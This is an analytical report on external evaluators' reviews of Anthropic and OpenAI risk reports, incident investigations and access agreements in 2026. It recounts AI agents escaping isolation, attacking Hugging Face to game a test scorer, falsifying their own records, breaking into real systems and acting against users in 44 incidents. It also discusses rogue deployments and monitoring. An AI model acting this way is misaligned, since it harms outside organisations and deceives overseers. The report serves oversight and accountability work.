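The marks in METR's table of verdicts depend partly on facts that are not in the developer's report, so they are a poor guide to its quality. A reader could easily miss this. For the main claim, the table lists "Significant issue(s)" for reasoning, "Sufficient" for information and "Agree" for the conclusion. METR reserves its worst mark, "critical", for problems serious enough to make it disagree with the developer's conclusion. It acknowledged that without evidence from outside the report, it would probably have asked for much more information, and marked some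 issues "critical" if the answers were not good enough.

The original and updated versions of this review differ on two points, both of which METR expected Anthropic to correct:

- One of the five employees Anthropic followed up with had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. The accurate result was fifteen people who thought so and one missing answer. METR called this a significant issue in the original and dropped it from the update.
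- Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements in the question, which slightly overstated the result. METR dropped this minor issue too.

Both versions criticize the survey's design and the argument, and both conclude that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's correction to its description of the survey did not improve the survey itself. METR recommends the original to readers, which is sensible because the update makes Anthropic's reporting look more careful than it was.

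METR had missed the same error two months earlier, even though its reviewers had asked more than two dozen questions. Its March review said that all five employees had changed their answers after the follow-up. METR learned otherwise only because it later asked for details of the survey and Anthropic told it about the missing answer.

METR's use of evidence from after the release makes sense if the aim is to judge Opus 4.6 as of May. But a developer deciding whether to release a model can't know that months of public use will go well, and a risk report is meant to show that the model is safe enough before it can cause harm. The evidence also covers only models that the public can use. Neither the report nor the review applied to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the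 company first had models of that class in February. Anthropic therefore already had a more capable model while METR was studying the case for Opus 4.6.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, did cover an unreleased model used internally, called "Model 2", as well as Claude Mythos 5, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026). Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of how the models had behaved in tests.

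Anthropic was not obliged to have the report reviewed externally. Under its revised safety policy, the company would only "work towards" seeking comprehensive, public external reviews (thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, could have requested a review but had not, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does include Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not independent.

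METR reviewed two sections that autumn, with very different access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. During Anthropic's checks, the reviewers made some minor changes in response to its comments but changed no conclusions. According to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, apparently about this review, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Reviewers who have only the document can find flaws in its argument but are less likely to find factual errors. The two most striking factual errors in the earlier reports, about chain-of-thought training and the survey, came out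 when METR asked Anthropic for more detail.

METR had far more information for the automated-research section. From 12 August to 29 October, it worked on a wider study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It also had a private version of the risk report.

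METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report understated how much development was accelerating.

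In the wider study, published the same day, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. The estimated speedup could be too high, because the index behind it measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and because growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

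METR treated employees' opinions much more cautiously in this study than Anthropic had in February. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

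Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was mostly assisting them, with fully autonomous work playing a smaller part. METR had said in May that the February report failed to consider a similar situation, in which progress speeds up while humans remain in charge. The acceleration was much smaller than the dramatic one METR had described and does not show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, but it shows that it was a mistake to rely on whether AI can replace an entry-level researcher.

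The redactions were also much heavier than before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful for its conclusions in the wider study. METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. The agreement still allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

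Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would help competitors and show others how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the causes of the acceleration but a weaker one for hiding its size. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of that size.

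Anthropic did not use its powers to suppress the main finding, even though the finding was awkward. In September, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and the company was planning to sell shares to the public later in November.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

METR also took part in the methodology review for OpenAI's gpt-oss, in which outside reviewers judged an experiment rather than a risk report. They gave their advice before the model's release, early enough for OpenAI to change the final procedure. The timing was especially important because a developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. According to METR's *Updates* page, it published its recommendations and OpenAI's response on 23 October 2025, more than two months after the release.

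### What changed as a result

The reviews have changed what Anthropic writes. The company revised the pilot report and the Opus 4.6 report while METR was still reviewing them, and METR expected it to correct the survey result in the February report. Some changes only clarified the wording, but others corrected errors that would have misled readers.

There is less evidence that the reviews changed how Anthropic tests its models. After the pilot, METR welcomed steps Anthropic had suggested to reduce training pressure on the chain of thought in future models. In May it recommended larger and more neutral surveys, and earlier indicators of progress, such as research spending and algorithmic efficiency. METR's autumn study used data of this kind. But McCandlish said Anthropic had started that process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, so the May review may not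 have prompted it.

No review is known to have changed Anthropic's overall conclusion about a model. The company changed a rating once, from "very low" to "low" for misalignment, because of its own test results. METR finished each review after the model was in public use, so the reviews could not have affected the first release of Opus 4, 4.1 or 4.6.

The terms of METR's reviews have improved slowly. In March and May 2026, Anthropic could block publication entirely, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic still had this veto in October because Jurkovic and colleagues had started work under older terms, but they expected future terms to be different.

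McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its AI was improving, including where the company stood against its safety policy. Anthropic will then have to say whether it agrees with METR that the company had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by July.

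## What happened when evaluators assessed several companies, and then a serious incident?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports started from an argument Anthropic had written. In two other assessments in 2026, METR gathered and interpreted the evidence itself. One covered four companies, and the other investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on another company. For both, METR had to negotiate what it could see and publish, and it disclosed a good deal about how this affected the results.

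### Four companies, one public report

In its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined whether AI agents working inside the leading developers could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the report in May.

All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR also used published system cards, its own tests of public models, and an exercise in which one of its employees had tested Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents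 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them. The evidence was two months old when the report came out, and METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. It could do this without waiting for a model release because it assessed companies rather than particular models.

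After METR wrote its private reports, each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. No company had a right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required the developer to approve the whole text. A company that disliked a conclusion could keep some of the supporting facts out of the public report, but METR could still publish the conclusion.

METR acknowledged that it had not designed this pilot to provide robust accountability. The most serious weakness was probably that a company could withdraw silently until it approved the disclosure of its non-public information. Approval came after the private reports, so a company could have read METR's assessment and then withdrawn without the public ever knowing that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't infer anything from the absence of a fifth company. The option to withdraw may also have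 affected the reports on the companies that stayed, because METR knew while writing the private versions that each of them could still leave.

METR offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with developers. It had no established process to copy and needed four competitors to agree to the same terms, so without the silent exit, some of them might not have agreed.

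The same concern affected smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and for marking them in the text. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but it biases a report if unflattering claims have to meet a higher standard than flattering ones. Readers can't check whether that happened here. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is little help to a customer or regulator who wants to know which of the four manages its agents best.

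METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the result as the most rigorous independent assessment yet of catastrophic risks from AI development. That may well be true, because METR had more access and more editorial freedom than in its earlier work, though both had been limited then.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which requires each AI agent to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some got into its internal systems. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), OpenAI later said that its models had also accessed accounts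 on four other services.

OpenAI asked METR for an outside assessment. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research did the work, which they describe in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis and valued that use at roughly $400,000.

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This is a fair question, but also the most likely to produce a mitigating answer. METR found that the test had contributed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target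 programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. METR did not examine the OpenAI agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans to prevent another incident.

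### From two days to six

METR originally had two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and they learned a great deal on each visit.

| Visit | Records available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work, then 200 more; the full set of messages arrived late on the last day | METR could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to study them and question staff | A better account of the agents' reasoning, and evidence that most of the relevant transcripts were missing |
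| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | A chronology of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of their own records |

To estimate how much was missing, METR took 100 of the messages at random, identified 15 that related to the attack, and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them. It traced only three of the 15 messages. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. Because 15 is a very small sample (three out of 15 is consistent with a true share from about 4% to 48%), OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some it had missed, it estimated that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

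By then METR had submitted two versions of its report. On 3 August it had told OpenAI which other records it would need for a more complete picture, but had offered to continue without them as long as it could describe the gap. OpenAI chose this because assembling the records would have taken substantial time. It supplied the larger set only after the second visit, once both sides had measured the gap. If they had stopped earlier, the public report would not have mentioned one of its main findings, that some agents had successfully falsified their records.

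OpenAI also changed how it selected the transcripts. It had assembled the earlier set by searching for signs of the intrusion, so METR was relying on OpenAI's idea of what an intrusion looked like. It chose most of the final set by searching for agents that had used the main message board, a simple method that METR could understand and test. When METR repeated its check on 100 new messages, it traced all but one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because one failure in 100 is also consistent with a true figure of about 95%.

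### Records that the agents had altered

Most transcripts in the final set of records were still missing some of the agent's activity, and some appeared to end early. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so METR estimated the times from clues such as an agent checking the clock. In tests, half of these estimates were within about 12 seconds of the correct time, but the worst was about nine hours off.

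The agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to notice. METR thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited messages on the message board, but could not rule this out because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained more control over its systems. Financial auditors have long had to consider that managers might have altered the accounts, and auditors of AI agents have to consider that either the company or the agents might have altered the evidence.

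About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model. METR could not question this model because OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either.

The three investigators could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI also had to raise METR's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and turn off the safety filters that had initially interfered with the analysis.

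METR found that these AI analysts had poor judgement. One missed a large amount of data when making a draft figure, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one reported that an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had a second AI analyst look at the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

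GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. METR saw no specific sign that it had lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have detected a lie. Using another developer's model might have avoided this conflict of interest, but would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

Because of this, some findings deserve more confidence than others. Early accounts said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Part of the evidence was an AI analysis of 100 agents that had joined the attack. It found that 97 showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for around 60% and solutions or other agents' work for roughly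 30%. METR had no time to check these labels in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The number of messages is more reliable because METR got it largely by searching the text and reassembling the files.

METR said that most human researchers with the same instructions and enough time would not have made most of the AI analysts' errors. But human researchers could not have studied this much material in six days.

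### What OpenAI removed and changed

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own.

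Other redactions are harder to assess. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and details of the technical resets that had wiped parts of the transcripts. METR's first calculation suggested that 7.5% of the agents' running time on the message board was missing because of the resets. METR thought this overstated the loss of activity and preferred an estimate of 3–4%. The difference is small, but readers can't check it because OpenAI redacted METR's reasons.

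METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, complained that OpenAI had redacted "many important details" about the main model, as MeriTalk reports. Both could be right, because a redaction statement covers only the questions the evaluator was allowed to ask. METR's conclusions were about what the agents did during a few days in July, and it could reach those without publishing how OpenAI had trained the model. Someone who wants to know whether the incident could happen again needs the training details much more.

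OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR responded by correcting errors and revising the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The investigators admitted in a footnote that fear of deterring future invitations had influenced their drafting, edits and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions on the seven questions.

The admission is useful, but readers can't tell from it which passages to be careful with. The conclusions are probably the least affected, since METR would have had to change a finding it believed. The wording is more likely to have been softened. METR described OpenAI as "very forthcoming" and thought the investigation set an excellent precedent. OpenAI did indeed eventually share far more records than it first supplied, and did so while its own investigation was still under way. But METR also had a reason to be generous, because it wanted other companies to follow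 OpenAI's example.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR's 91-page analysis and OpenAI's own 37-page report both came out on 26 August. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment had informed its own analysis, and METR relied on records that OpenAI supplied, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

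### The investigation METR had proposed

On 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. They would try to determine what the agents had done and why, including how training had produced the behaviour.

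| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Establish which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or deceived people | Covered, for 26 June to 13 July |
| Find out whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances | Not covered |
| Trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the planned fixes would work | Not covered |
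| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Get complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for the main message board |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Spend weeks or months on a full investigation | Six days on site, and four weeks from agreement to publication |

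The biggest difference is that METR did not investigate causes. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. If so, changing that training might fix part of the problem. METR mentioned this possibility but did not test it, because testing was out of scope.

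METR had not promised more than this. Its proposal allowed for narrower investigations that would establish basic facts quickly, and the Institute for Security and Technology noted in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that METR had said explicitly that it was not conducting a comprehensive root-cause investigation. METR did better on transcripts and interviews than the original two days would have allowed. But a fast investigation should be followed by a full one, and this agreement did not provide for that.

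Critics focused on the same limits. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that commentators asked why METR had only six days and why OpenAI had restricted the scope. In a letter quoted in Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing information publicly. He also pointed out that the investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. He is right on both points, though the public knows about the second only because METR disclosed it.

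Hawley's letter shows another danger of a narrow scope. He cited METR's findings while accusing OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk notes that METR had not determined when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. Hawley may have had other evidence, but a reader of his letter could easily think that the outside investigators had confirmed his accusation.

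Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI raised a more basic objection, reported in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The new body could bring in experts such as METR and compel companies to hand over documents. It could have set its own dates and questions, but it would still have had to deal with the altered records and the volume of text.

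### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's agreement with METR covers cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. It allows for wider access to transcripts and staff, which is closer to what METR proposed. The two sides can extend the initial eight weeks, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

In August, before the investigation began, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR when it found a set that its first search had missed. This led it to a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other cases as serious as these four.

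Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it attributed them partly to the models' reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. In September it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It had rerun parts of one incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, and Claude Mythos 5 had often continued anyway. Anthropic published the transcript of that incident, so outsiders can now check some of the evidence it had withheld in July.

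METR still has plenty to investigate. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the source of the biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. It had also studied the fourth incident much less closely than the other three. Eight weeks from the agreement's announcement on 9 September would have ended in early November, but by 23 November METR had listed no report on the incidents among its publications.

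## What access and publication rights do evaluators inside companies have?

METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face and spent much of their short stay working out which records were missing. An embedded evaluator, whose staff already work inside the company, would know where the records are and could follow up a problem before the company decided to show it to anyone. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let such evaluators in. By late November both had signed agreements, on very different terms.

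### The promises of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made Anthropic the first developer to commit to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei wanted governments to require the same of other leading developers, but Anthropic's promise did not depend on that.

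Amodei said Anthropic's own documents were not enough because, although its system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). METR's reviews of the risk reports had the same limitation because they started from Anthropic's text. Amodei argued that an embedded evaluator could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims to do (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

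He also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni*, he promised that the company could not hide conclusions merely because they were unfavourable. Anthropic could still redact material for other reasons, so the strength of the promise depends on what those reasons are.

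Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. The comparison fits embedded evaluators' access better than their authority, because they are there at the company's invitation, while a bank can't send its regulator away.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge, which thezvi dates to 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared. Altman also used the phrase "employee-like access". Within days OpenAI had said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Under its proposal, the company and the evaluator would agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. The evaluator would control its findings, and the company could protect sensitive information. This is a sensible way to organise a test, but an employee who notices something odd can usually look into it without first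 renegotiating the scope of the job.

At the end of September, President Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page document is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

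Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of checks that each company agreed to when it signed. The first is internal controls on models during training and use, and the second is an internal team that makes sure the controls work. The third is an outside check, for which the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The fourth is a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

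According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a testing method for the outside assessments, and it leaves standards to later meetings between the companies. An evaluator who checks whether controls operate "as intended" measures them against the company's own intentions, so weak controls that work as designed would pass. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the results, so a company could keep its promise by commissioning a confidential report for its board.

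### What evaluators asked for

In September, evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the signatories wanted evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, already had a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party assessments.

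In October METR added its own proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. It wanted developers to let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones reports that this included the training code and the company's simulation tools.

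Using an employee's access as the standard is practical because the company has already decided what its own safety researchers need to do their jobs. An outsider can't list every database it might need because it doesn't know which ones exist. But employees don't all have the same access, so a promise of "employee-like" access means little unless the company specifies which employees.

### The October negotiations

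In the talks that followed, the companies' positions were less generous than their promises. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. One of these people said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

Both companies replied to the story. Anthropic said that it did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got used to working together. The reply partly confirmed the story, because a right to approve reports is editorial control.

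OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. That would be a change from June, when METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. But if OpenAI defines "confidential information" broadly enough, it could still remove most of the evidence from a report, even without the right to reject it.

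The companies' main worry was that evaluators might take trade secrets to a competitor. One measure under discussion would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is a reasonable precaution for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would have been very damaging. There are so few experienced evaluators that each company might have ended up with one of its own, and nobody could have compared the companies. METR later signed agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the rule, if adopted, did not keep METR out of either company.

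Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". She said that without agreed standards, developers could control the access evaluators depend on, which gives developers leverage over the reports. This is hard to dispute, but in October the evaluators also had some leverage, because both chief executives had publicly made promises that anyone could compare with the final terms.

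### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. CNA, which carried the Reuters report, describes three tiers of access that the company is developing:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can dispute the redactions in public.
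- The third tier has similar publication rights, together with access like an employee's.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Those teams are a good choice of employees to match, since they do the work that METR is supposed to check. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

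Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can then say publicly what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. If Anthropic redacted something merely because it was embarrassing, METR could therefore object in public. METR can't reveal the withheld information, though, so readers would still have to decide whom to believe.

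UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as grounds for redaction, but it introduces the list with "include", so there may be others. CNA instead says METR can't see any of the three. If CNA is right, Anthropic should seldom need to redact them. Keeping customer data from evaluators protects third parties and deprives readers of little. Withholding architecture details is more of a problem, because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning is visible to anyone monitoring it.

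The lower tiers are much more restrictive. SecureBio, for example, has only first-tier access. After a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, it is now assessing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It needs permission to publish, although Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access and better publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face, among others. The terms that attracted the most attention apply to only one evaluator, and others described as "independent" may have different access and publication rights depending on their tier.

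In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs called the access a real step but doubted that six people were enough. He thought the banking comparison worked against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, by contrast, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

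Both men work for firms that sell security services, and neither had seen the arrangement in practice. But METR struggled to read the Hugging Face transcripts, which supports Krell's point about volume. Six people with access to a whole company will have far more to read, although they will also have more than six days to read it.

### OpenAI's summer pilot

OpenAI had already tried an embedded evaluation before Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined part of the company's internal safeguards, with access to code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff on site and worked on company devices that never left the premises. They found weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards.

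According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, though they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future.

Keeping the details of the weaknesses private was reasonable, but preventing the evaluators from disclosing redactions is much harder to justify. A sentence saying that OpenAI had removed two paragraphs, and that neither affected the conclusions, would not help an attacker. OpenAI accepted such statements in the Hugging Face investigation, which overlapped with the pilot. The difference probably reflects what the two sides negotiated for each project more than any principle about what is dangerous to reveal.

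### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it called the first phase of its embedded assessments. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

Each evaluator has a separate task. Apollo's is the most ambitious. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. They will assess four claims:

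1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three. Six people working for four months amounts to two person-years, whereas Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Still, no amount of searching could prove the second and third claims, so Apollo's promise to list the questions it could not assess is important.

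METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. METR can sample checkpoints from the run, read records of what the model did, and choose its own priorities. A second, broader assessment would examine the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but it was only "preliminarily agreed".

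Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs in the later stages of training. Both intend to follow this with about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work, and it fits the Frontier Model Forum's description of supplementation better than any definition of an audit.

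The table compares the main terms of the two companies' agreements. A dash means that the announcements and news reports quoted here do not specify the term.

| Agreement | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | Approval and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Amodei pledged "ongoing" access | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | No approval; redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
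| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | One review | – | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about models subverting their developer | Four months | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
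| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | – | – | – |
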